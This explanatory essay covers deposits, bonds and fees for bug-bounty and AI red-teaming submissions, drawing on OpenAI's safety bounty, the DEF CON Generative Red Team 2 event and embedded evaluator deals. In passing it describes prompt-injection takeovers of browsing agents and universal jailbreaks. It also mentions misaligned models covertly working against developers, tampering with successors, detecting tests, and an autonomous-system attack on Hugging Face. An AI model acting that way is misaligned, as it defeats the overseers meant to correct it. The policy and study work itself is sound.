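# Deposits, Bonds and Fees for Submitting AI Evaluations, Bug Reports and Model Audits

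## What a submission stake is and what it is meant to do

A stake gate is any rule that makes people put money at risk before an organisation considers what they submit. Some academic journals charge authors a fee with every manuscript, and Britain for a time charged workers who took an employer to a tribunal. Bug bounties are standing offers to pay outsiders for valid reports of faults, usually security faults in software, and some require a deposit with each report. Interest in stake gates has grown since AI made bug reports easy to write, because many programmes now receive more than their staff can comfortably check.

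Companies that build AI models also depend on outsiders to find faults. Some are red-teamers, who deliberately try to make an AI system fail or misbehave and hope for a reward. Others are independent critics, testers whom the developer neither pays nor chooses and who may not want a reward. The same stake affects these two groups very differently.

### The path of an outside report

A researcher, or a program the researcher runs, finds a product doing something it should not. The researcher writes up the fault, ideally with steps to reproduce it, and submits the report to the developer or to a platform such as HackerOne, which takes in reports for many companies. A reviewer then triages the report, checking whether it is valid, new and in scope. *Agents vs. agents*, an account by the search-software company Elastic of its own bug bounty, divides triage into stages. The reviewer extracts the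 claim, decides whether the behaviour is a fault or a feature the researcher misunderstood, asks who could realistically exploit it and whether that person already has equivalent access, confirms that the company still maintains the affected version, scores the severity, and works out whether anyone can reproduce the problem.

The adjudicator is whoever decides whether a submission is valid. There are usually more possible verdicts than valid and invalid. The *Bug Bounty* guide for researchers on the Cantina platform has separate statuses for confirmed, duplicate, rejected, spam and disputed findings. A confirmed report normally earns the submitter money or public credit, and either the submitter or the developer may publish the details once the developer has fixed the fault. However, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) notes that when several people report the same bug,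 only the first receives the reward.

Weak reports are not new. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), which draws on Google's internal records, notes that most reports to Google's programmes lead to no product bug. Developers could tolerate this while a report took real work to write. Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, writes in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that reports with a 1% chance of being right used to be rare, that checking one took little effort compared with thinking up the attack, and that a follow-up question put a real burden on the person who had to answer it. Language models removed all of these constraints. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes AI-written reports that look convincing but contain fabricated evidence or shallow reasoning, so a reviewer must read closely to dismiss them.

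At Elastic, a senior security engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, and the company received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. Checking may not always take this much work. Elastic has built an AI triage agent that costs about $2 per report and agreed with its engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. But in the sample Elastic used for tuning, people had accepted only 68% of the reports that the agent would accept, and an engineer still makes the final decision on every report. As such systems improve, the argument for charging submitters weakens, because it rests on reports being easier to write than to check.

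### Four kinds of stake

| Stake | If the submission succeeds | If it fails | Who gains the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Submitter gets it back | Submitter may forfeit it | Platform, developer or a third party |
| Bond | Claimant gets it back | Claimant forfeits it | Often the successful challenger, at least in part |
| Submission fee | Submitter does not get it back | Submitter does not get it back | Whoever runs the process |
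| Burned fee | Submitter does not get it back | Submitter does not get it back | Nobody |

Submitters get their deposit back if the submission meets a stated standard, which need not be validity. Cantina refunds deposits on valid reports and on reports that are wrong but legitimate. Submitters forfeit the deposit for spam, low-effort AI submissions and inflated claims of severity. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) notes in its survey of recent anti-spam rules that the platform itself keeps the forfeited money.

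A bond works the same way but secures a claim that someone else may contest. UMA, a system for settling prediction markets, typically requires a $750 bond from a person who proposes an outcome and the same from a challenger, according to *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026). *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) proposes a scheme for published content in which a jury decides between the two sides and the winner takes part of the loser's bond.

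A submitter loses the submission fee whatever the verdict. A burned fee is a submission fee in cryptocurrency that the system permanently destroys. Nobody then has a financial reason to attract submissions just to collect fees, but the fee also can't pay the people who do the checking. Both kinds of fee have to apply to each submission separately. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in high-loss fields, points out that a flat fee or subscription makes every further submission nearly free, and the further submissions cause the trouble.

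Developers could instead punish bad reports afterwards, and many ban repeat offenders. Willison (2025) quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, announcing instant bans for AI slop and adding, "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time." But a banned reporter can open a new account for free. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), which designs payments for open technical challenges, states formally that where identities are free, an organiser can collect a penalty only from money the participant has already posted. The paper nonetheless rejects deposits for its own payment design. In its simulated challenge, a deposit that covered most penalties would be about $3,260 for each accepted improvement, roughly twice what the improvement earns on average, and honest participants would sometimes lose money because of an unlucky measurement.

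### Origins in the fight against junk mail

The idea of making senders give something up predates bug bounties on the web. In *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail*, presented at a cryptography conference in 1992, Dwork and Naor proposed that anyone who wanted access to a shared resource should first compute a moderately hard function, such as extracting square roots modulo a prime. Someone sending one message would barely notice the delay, but someone sending millions would need a great deal of computing time. This resembles a burned fee, since the sender gives up something that nobody receives.

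The "attention bond", described in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006), introduced money as the stake. A recipient publishes a price, and a stranger who wants to reach her must post a bond of at least that amount. The system delivers every message that carries a bond. After reading the message, she may seize or release the bond as she likes, and she can exempt welcome senders from future bonds. A flat tax on messages raises the cost of good and bad mail equally, but the expected cost of a bond is the posted price multiplied by the chance of seizure. A welcome sender can therefore face a low cost and a spammer a high one, even though both post the same sum.

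The recipient could seize every bond, but Loder and colleagues give several reasons why she might not: a refund shows the sender that the contact was welcome, a reputation for fair dealing attracts other good senders, recipients may compete for senders' attention, and people who expect to write to each other again can avoid the trouble of charging. Most of these reasons depend on a future relationship. A fraudster has none to protect, and Cohen concedes that scammers could advertise bounties for fake projects full of security holes, keep submitters' money and refuse to pay the bounties. Loder and colleagues also consider sending seized bonds to a charity or the government, so that the recipient would not profit from misclassifying mail. A reader of Cohen's proposal suggested the same for bug bounties.

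Evidence from email is limited. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which charging postage for email made senders more selective and led them to send fewer messages. Charges that varied with use had more effect than flat ones, but recipients did not treat postage as a sign that a message was worth reading. In *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, Lim (2008) objected that hijacked computers might make attention bonds unworkable. Loder and colleagues had raised the same objection to computational puzzles.

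An adjudicator can be wrong about a bug report, because whether a security fault exists is a question of fact. With email, the recipient is the authority on whether she wanted the message.

### When a submission pays

Let p be the chance that a report is valid, new and in scope, R the reward for such a report, c the cost of writing it and D the deposit. Suppose for now that the adjudicator never errs and that every failed report forfeits its deposit. A successful submitter gains R and recovers D, an unsuccessful one loses D, and both have spent c. The expected gain is therefore

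pR − (1 − p)D − c

which is positive when

p > (c + D) / (R + D).

With a fee F in place of the deposit, the submitter pays in every case. The expected gain is pR − F − c, and submission pays when

p > (c + F) / R.

Suppose a successful report earns $5,000 and any report costs $1 to write. With no stake, a report is worth sending if its chance of success is above 0.02%. A $100 deposit raises that threshold to 1.98%, and a $100 fee raises it to 2.02%. Without a stake, somebody who sends a thousand reports, each with a 0.1% chance of success, expects to make about $4,000. At Elastic's rates, the recipient would spend at least 500 hours on those reports and find perhaps one real fault. With the deposit, the sender would expect to lose about $95,900.

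A 2% threshold is still low. It removes the lottery-ticket submissions Cohen complains about, but even a submitter whose reports are wrong 19 times out of 20 makes money. Setting the threshold at 50% for a $5,000 reward would require a deposit of almost $5,000.

The stake also gives submitters a reason to check their reports first, an effect the threshold alone does not capture. Suppose a check costing k shows for certain whether a report is valid. Skipping it saves k but wastes c + D if the report is false, so checking is the better choice when k is less than (1 − p)(c + D). For a report with an even chance of being valid, that limit is 50 cents with no deposit and $50.50 with a $100 deposit, which is enough to pay for some actual work. Encouraging this check is the main purpose of a stake, which, in the terms Loder and colleagues use, shifts the burden of classification to the sender, who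 knows the content better. In a bug bounty, however, a researcher who stops to check may lose the reward to somebody faster.

Submitters can do this checking. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) describes a team that sent 53 reports of bugs found by AI-assisted fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Before submitting, the team reran each failure on the latest version and had a reviewer look for mistakes in the team's own test code. When the paper appeared, maintainers had confirmed about 70% of the reports and rejected only two; most of the rest awaited a definite answer. Crashes are among the easier faults to prove, so other kinds of findings would probably be confirmed less often.

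**Errors by the adjudicator.** Now let e be the rate of wrongful rejection, the chance that the adjudicator judges a valid submission invalid. The chance of success falls from p to (1 − e)p, and the threshold for a deposit becomes

p > (c + D) / ((1 − e)(R + D)).

At an error rate of 20%, the threshold in the example rises from 1.98% to 2.48%, and the expected gain for a researcher who is certain of her finding drops from $4,999 to $3,979. Only $20 of that loss comes from the deposit, and the rest is the reward she should have received. When rewards are large, then, most of the harm from an unreliable adjudicator would occur even without a stake.

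Such errors happen. Oyama and colleagues describe a complaint from GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials. Triagers had closed its reports of exposed private keys without a bounty because they wanted proof of exploitation, which GitGuardian could have supplied only by carrying out an active attack. Sophos, a security firm that runs its own bounty, considers disagreements over reproducibility, severity and scope normal and gives them as one reason for using an outside platform.

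**Generous refunds.** Cohen wants to refund the deposit to anyone who was "at all earnest", even if mistaken, and Cantina's rule is similar. If an invalid report forfeits its deposit only with probability f, then fD replaces D in the first formula. A submitter who loses the deposit on 5% of invalid reports needs only a 0.12% chance of success, compared with 1.98% for one who always loses it. Such a rule makes honest people much safer, provided the adjudicator can tell an earnest mistake from a careless one, which polished AI prose has made harder. If arguments over earnestness become too much, Cohen would turn the deposit into a fee that the evaluator may return at its discretion.

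The formulas also assume that the submitter is risk neutral, has the cash on hand and can wait for a verdict. A risk-neutral submitter cares only about average gains, so she would accept a 98% chance of losing $101 for a 2% chance of a large enough gain. These assumptions don't hold for everyone. Oyama and colleagues note that deposits are a greater burden on researchers without conventional banking, and *Flow-by-Flow* objects that monetary barriers disadvantage people with few resources, while a rich submitter can pay for any number of attempts.

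The assumption I would trust least is hidden in p itself, which has to be the submitter's own estimate.

Elastic tries to reproduce some of the reports that pass its first analysis. About half of those attempts fail to confirm the finding, often because the researcher tested an old version or mistook intended behaviour for a fault. A stake discourages submitters who are unsure of their findings, so an overconfident submitter goes ahead while a careful one with a better finding may stay away.

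### A submitter who seeks no reward

Reward matters as much as confidence. The table keeps the $1 writing cost and the $100 stake and changes only R.

| Reward | Threshold with no stake | With a $100 deposit | With a $100 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.002% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| $5,000 | 0.02% | 1.98% | 2.02% |
| $500 | 0.2% | 16.8% | 20.2% |
| $100 | 1% | 50.5% | Never pays |
| $0 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

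A fixed stake therefore does less to deter unlikely reports as the prize grows. A report with a 1% chance of winning $50,000 is still worth submitting with a $100 deposit. To keep the break-even chance near 2%, the deposit would have to be about $1,020.

At the bottom of the table the reward R is zero, and the deposit formula gives a break-even probability of (c + D)/D, or 101%. That is impossible, so an unpaid critic can only lose money. If she has a 90% chance of being right and correct submissions are wrongly rejected 10% of the time, she succeeds 81% of the time. On average she loses $20 under the deposit, including the dollar spent on writing, compared with $101 every time under the fee.

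People also report faults without being paid. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* notes that some programmes pay no money and rely on reputation, and a critic may just want the fault fixed. If success is worth V dollars to her, V replaces R. The critic in the example would go ahead under the deposit if she valued success at about $25 or more, but under the fee only at about $125 or more. The choice between deposit and fee therefore matters a good deal to her, though it hardly affects someone seeking $5,000.

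A deposit also changes the adjudicator's incentives. A developer that keeps forfeited deposits gains $5,100 by wrongly rejecting a $5,000 report: the $5,000 reward it avoids paying and the $100 deposit. When a report carries no reward, the deposit is the developer's only direct financial gain from wrongly rejecting it. A fee creates no such gain, since the developer keeps it whether it accepts or rejects the report.

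### What to count

Two quantities show how well a stake gate works. One is the validity rate, the share of submitted reports that are real and in scope. HackerOne, which sells triage services, says on its *Hai Triage* page that 60–80% of submissions are invalid, which implies a validity rate of 20–40%. The other is the number of valid reports that people don't send because of the stake.

A deposit can raise the share of reports that are valid while leaving more real faults unreported. For example, a programme might receive 1,000 reports, 50 of them valid. If it introduces a deposit and receives 60 reports the next year, 30 of them valid, the validity rate has risen from 5% to 50% and staff have far less to read, but 20 real faults may have gone unreported.

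Oyama and colleagues model this loss as a race between researchers and attackers to find severe bugs. Anti-spam rules add a cost for researchers but not for attackers, who never submit anything. In the main numerical example, a higher cost cuts the pool of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Each remaining researcher then wins more often, so a platform that tracks success per researcher would see an improvement even though attackers find more bugs first. The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out the benefit of anti-spam rules because it contains no low-quality reports. It is therefore better evidence that a platform can miss the loss than that the loss is usually large.

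A developer can't count the reports it never receives, so it has to infer the loss from a fall in the number of valid reports. This fall is easier to detect than the resulting harm. In the same example, detecting it takes about 13 observed reports, whereas detecting the rise in breaches takes about 112 breaches. Oyama and colleagues also offer a cautious test, under which the rule has helped if the money saved on triage and bounties exceeds the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Failing the test doesn't show whether the rule helped or hurt, because attackers may never find the bugs that went unreported.

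## How AI companies admit outside testers and reports today

At the end of 2026, most outsiders who test AI models put up no money. Developers choose who gets access, require many testers to keep information confidential, and give the deepest access to well-known organisations. Almost anyone can report a security fault in a public product, but the more access testers have to an unreleased model, the more control the developer has over who can test it and what they may publish.

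### Bounties for security and safety faults

OpenAI runs one bounty for security faults and another for harmful behaviour by its AI products. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional critical finding in the security bounty can now earn that sum. A prize that large makes a report worth sending even if it is very unlikely to win.

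OpenAI judges reports about its own products. Under its policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities, it aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, and its security team then decides whether the fault is real and how severe it is. OpenAI asks the reporter not to publicise the details while it works on a fix, and it also keeps the report confidential. It directs reports of AI safety problems to separate channels.

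According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks in which planted text takes over an AI agent, such as one that browses the web for a user, and makes it do harm or expose sensitive information. The takeover must work at least half the time to count. The bounty also covers agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, outputs that reveal the company's confidential information, and weaknesses in the systems that enforce rules on accounts.

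That last condition makes the reporter do some checking before she submits, which is also the main purpose of a deposit. But it can also lead a developer to reject valid reports, because the same attack on a language model may succeed once and fail the next time. Ordinary software bugs seldom cause this problem. Suppose a triager reruns a reported attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. An attack that works on 20% of attempts would be accepted about 3% of the time. An attack that works on exactly half of attempts, and so should qualify, would be rejected 38% of the time, and one that works on 60% would still be rejected 17% of the time. With a hundred reruns and the same 50% threshold, the rejection rate for the 60% attack falls to about 2%. A developer can therefore avoid most of these errors, but only by spending more on each report.

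Some bounties admit only people the company has picked. In July 2026 OpenAI's private Bio Safety Bounty offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, here a single method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards against biological misuse. Researchers anywhere could apply, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026), but applying did not guarantee a place. Screening people before they submit reports keeps the reviewers' workload small and limits how many people OpenAI invites to look for a dangerous method. However, a newcomer with a good idea and no record has little to put in an application.

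None of these bounties appears to charge for entry. A search of OpenAI's published policies and contract terms, evaluators' announcements and press coverage of the bounties found no deposit or submission fee. The search did not cover the full entry rules of some bounties, including Anthropic's and Google's AI bounties. Google has restricted submissions to at least one other programme, its open source bounty, which SecurityWeek reports has temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports.

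### Paying the tester first

The British government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, reversed the usual order of payment in a bounty it ran in late 2024. It wanted new tests of whether AI agents could do dangerous things on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. It also wanted better "scaffolding", the tools and prompts that help an agent finish a task, so that its tests would not underestimate what a model could do.

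Applicants first sent only a design or proposal, and a member of the institute's technical staff reviewed each one. Those whose evaluation ideas passed received £2,000 for computing costs, then built the evaluation with feedback. The institute expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development for a finished task that met its criteria, or £3,000–£15,000 in total, and more for exceptional work.

The advance could decide whether the work was worth starting. Suppose an evaluation needs £2,000 of computing and 30 hours of labour, which the builder values at £50 an hour, and earns £3,000 if it succeeds. Her total cost is £3,500, so without the advance she would lose £500 even if she were certain to succeed. If the advance covers the computing, she risks only £1,500 of her own time and breaks even at a 50% chance of success.

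The institute bears the loss if an evaluation fails, and an applicant could in principle take the £2,000 and deliver very little. The scheme therefore depends on how well staff can judge a design before anyone builds it. Bad designs don't seem to have overwhelmed them, since the institute responded to higher-than-expected interest by extending the deadline by two weeks. Paying in advance makes sense for work that is scarce and expensive to produce, but is unnecessary for a bug report that a model can write for a dollar.

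### Generative Red Team 2

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes Generative Red Team 2, an open bounty held over two days in August 2024 at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

Participants had to find flaws, which the rules defined as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The organisers therefore had to state that intent in a model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately filled the card with claims no model could meet. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and a second model, WildGuard, would block harmful uses. A report succeeded if it showed that the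 card was wrong. Most participants challenged the claims about blocking.

The panel's adjudicators came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety programme, with help from two companies and some volunteers. They asked whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. To save effort, the panel reviewed a report in full only after the report had passed some quicker checks, and it sent most reports back at the first check.

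The usual reason was that the participant had shown a single failure of a familiar kind. In conventional security, one working attack proves a vulnerability, but every language model fails some of the time, so one bad answer does not show that the documentation is wrong. The panel wanted evidence of systematic failures, which hackers were not used to collecting.

**Changes during the event.** During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt and a $500 prize for a systematic failure. The smaller prize kept people participating, but it also drew a flood of jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce to earn $50 each. By the end of that day, the panel had kept entry free but ruled that jailbreaks had to meet the $500 standard to win a prize.

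The panel turned down one security engineer's first single-prompt attacks, which annoyed him. He then won some of the $50 prizes, but was annoyed again when the panel disqualified jailbreaks. After several conversations with the adjudicators, he produced systematic demonstrations, won two $500 prizes and received a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. His total of $2,350 was almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. Losing a deposit on each rejected attempt would also have made him more likely to give up.

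A second participant, a policy researcher, read the card carefully and noticed that its broad wording implied that OLMo could give legal advice. The researcher showed, without any clever attack, that OLMo readily did so, sometimes with invented content. The panel then rewrote the card to exclude that use.

The organisers had only three months to prepare and combined four separate pieces of software. Participants had no built-in way to mark which outputs were harmful, and many did not know what a good report looked like, so staff ended up running a help desk. While reading reports, the panel found that it had connected WildGuard to OLMo more loosely than it had intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of refusing the request directly. Participants could not see this, and many of their reports were partly about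 that setting.

Other difficulties would remain even with better software. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on why the user wants it, and on local law and custom. The panel took legal and scientific questions to specialists, who happened to be on hand. McGregor and colleagues suspect the panel coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds, and they expect a product with ordinary users to attract more varied reports. They suggest that a developer that can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.

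Outright misrepresentation was a smaller problem. The system logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could show only the failures and hide the successes. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data, and McGregor and colleagues say they would block such submitters in a commercial programme. They also recommend filtering submitters by past success, as the bounty platform Bugcrowd does for its paying clients. Some participants took part partly to build such a record.

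The paper does not say what share of the reports were valid. If the panel paid only the two standard prizes and the one bonus, between 20 and 110 of the 200 reports earned money, which is too wide a range to compare with other bounties. The adjudicators also wrote the paper, so it describes the rejections from their point of view. There is stronger evidence that some people whose first reports were useless sent good ones a day later, after somebody explained what was wrong. That depended on adjudicators and participants being in the same room.

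AI Village, which hosts the Generative Red Team events, concedes in *Generative Red Team 3* that the findings from the first two were in formats that vendors found hard to use at scale. Participants found novel failures at the second event but not at the first. However, the organisers had assumed that the tests behind the model card were reliable, and some turned out to be faulty. For the third event, they planned to pay people for finding errors and gaps in the tests.

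### Evaluators inside the companies

Organisations that test models before release work under contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, so it can contest findings as well as protect confidential information.

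By 2026 some assessors thought such testing came too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that year's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do serious damage inside its developer long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with access only to the model cannot examine, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

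In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators something close to an employee's access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work under a new arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

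Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto: it could block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The veto did not prevent criticism earlier that year either. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

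A reviewer chosen by the developer can publish an unwelcome review. But two uncensored reviews can't show how a developer would use a veto when the findings are really damaging, and a reviewer who hopes for further access may soften a draft before the developer sees it.

Redactions limited the first large assessment under the new terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know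 roughly what is missing, but they cannot repeat METR's analysis of it and have to trust its judgement. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects many of the terms of the assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each assessor's own terms.

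| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; nothing public on internal-only models |
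| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, especially during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to delay publication and to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. According to Apollo's summary of its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls its freedom to describe such limits "meta-transparency".

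Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will give the complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can see what OpenAI removed from the public version, which provides a check, although the committee is part of the organisation under assessment.

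OpenAI gave its outside assessors less access than many people had expected. Transluce, one of the four assessors, does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

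The four assessors also differ in how independent they look. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Unlike a bounty, where the developer judges an outsider's report, an outside evaluation lets the outsider judge the developer. The developer still decides who can do the evaluation and how much of their evidence the public sees. Readers have to rely on the evaluators' reputation when evidence is withheld, so developers have good reason to prefer well-known organisations. An unknown tester with the same access and redactions would convince hardly anyone.

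### Critics without an invitation

Independent critics have none of these agreements. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (Longpre, 2024) describes the problems they face. Security researchers have established channels for reporting software faults, guidance from the US Department of Justice, and bounties, of which Google alone pays about $12 million a year. In 2024, researchers who found other kinds of fault in AI systems had nothing comparable. If an attack worked on several companies' models, they had to track down individual employees at each company, and they might not know who else used a vulnerable model. Some academics posted their findings on social media immediately so that nobody else could publish them first.

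Researchers outside the leading laboratories told Longpre and his co-authors that they feared losing their accounts for breaking the terms of service, as had already happened at several companies. Some also worried about their chances of later getting a job at these companies. Companies gave explicit permission to test only through access programmes whose members they selected, and Longpre argues that this skews who does the research and which problems they study.

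Longpre proposes a safe harbour, a voluntary commitment by a company not to punish good-faith research. To qualify, researchers would have to test only in-scope models, report their findings through an agreed process, give the company time before they publish, avoid harming users or systems, and follow strict privacy rules. He considers these conditions verifiable and says the commitment would not protect malicious use. About 350 researchers signed an open letter asking for basic protections and fairer access.

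McGregor and colleagues, who include Longpre, want AI companies to join one coordinated system for reporting flaws across the industry, with a public database similar to the one the US government keeps for software vulnerabilities. Examples of accepted reports would show newcomers what to aim for and reduce duplicates. The group also wants legal protection for independent testers where a company has no reporting programme.

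OpenAI's safety bounty now addresses part of Longpre's complaint by giving outsiders a channel and a reward for reporting some faults that are not conventional security bugs. It does little for outsiders who find a fault beyond its scope or an attack that affects several companies.

Anthropic says it can't share everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. McGregor and colleagues accept part of this, noting that publishing a flaw warns users but also gives attackers a guide until somebody fixes it. These are good reasons to control who sees unreleased models and internal documents, but weaker reasons to restrict tests of a product that anyone can already use, because the tester sees only what a paying customer could see.

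The harder problem with a safe harbour is that a tester proves her good faith only at the end, by reporting responsibly. While she is testing a model's safeguards, her prompts may look exactly like those of someone who wants the dangerous answer, so a company that suspends accounts automatically will catch some honest testers before they have reported anything. Longpre and his co-authors found no good process for explaining or justifying such suspensions. Even a tester who has never posted a deposit may therefore risk losing her account, with no stated standard for getting it back.

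## Blockchain bug bounties that charge for each report

Some people who report faults in blockchains now have to pay to do so, which doesn't seem to be the case for people who report faults in AI products. The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, and Jump Crypto, which develops the Firedancer program for the Solana blockchain, both require a burned fee with every report.

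A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. Each computer runs a program called a client, and competing teams write different clients. A fault in a client can stop payments, leave computers disagreeing about who owns what or, at worst, let an attacker create money. Both bounties therefore offer large rewards for serious faults, which also gives people a reason to send speculative reports.

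### Ethereum's burned fee

The Ethereum Foundation requires researchers to destroy some ETH, Ethereum's currency, before they can report a fault. The transaction unlocks the submission form for a limited time, and there are no refunds. The Foundation discards a report without replying if it is out of scope, falls below the lowest severity level or lacks a clear proof of concept (a working demonstration of the fault).

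The Foundation calls the burn "small" but gives no figure in its rules or guidance, and the form fills in the amount only when somebody uses it. The Foundation doesn't appear to have announced a start date. A free Google form, the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Bug Bounty Submission*, was still online at the end of November 2025, and the paid form was in use by 17 May 2026. Spam was already a problem before the burn. In October 2025 Fredrik Svantes, who runs the bounty, explained in Sherlock's *Security Lessons from the oldest bug bounty program* (2025) how he separated AI spam from real faults.

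Producing the proof of concept probably takes an honest researcher more effort than paying the burn. For a fault in a client, the Ethereum Foundation wants the researcher to reproduce the fault on a small private network started with a tool called Kurtosis, or to supply a reproducible test of how a transaction changes Ethereum's records. A unit test, which runs one piece of code on its own, is not enough, because the rest of the network might prevent the problem. The Foundation also rejects demonstrations that start from an impossible situation, such as a network with no validators, the participants who vote on which transactions are correct. For a fault in a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions that Ethereum can run, the researcher must supply code that triggers the fault and compare an affected version of the compiler with a correct one.

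The Foundation's experience running its own AI agents on Ethereum software helps explain these rules. Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, writes that the agents found real bugs, including one that let an attacker remotely crash part of the software that clients use to exchange messages. But most of the agents' candidate findings were wrong, duplicates or out of scope, and sorting the findings took far more work than producing them. Agents also wrote demonstrations that ran successfully but proved nothing, which they produce as quickly and confidently as real ones. Some crashed only a debugging version of the software that nobody deploys. Others passed a function a value that earlier checks would have rejected if an attacker had sent it.

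A ban on unit tests and impossible situations rules out many of these. The Foundation has also published a version of its requirements for AI agents, with a checklist whose last step is to reproduce the fault. A researcher's agent can run much the same checks before she pays. The burn gives her a reason to run them, but without the checklist she might not know which checks the Foundation cares about.

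Baxevanis adds that acceptance rates vary widely between targets, and that almost no reports on mature, heavily audited code are accepted. He declines to publish the team's figures. A researcher whose agent did well on a neglected project could easily overestimate her chances on one of Ethereum's older clients and so pay the burn.

The Ethereum Foundation pays up to $2,000 for a low-severity bug, $10,000 for medium, $50,000 for high and $1 million for critical. It pays nothing for a bug that another researcher has already reported or the maintainers already know about, and its panel alone decides awards.

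### Firedancer's fee and the contest before it

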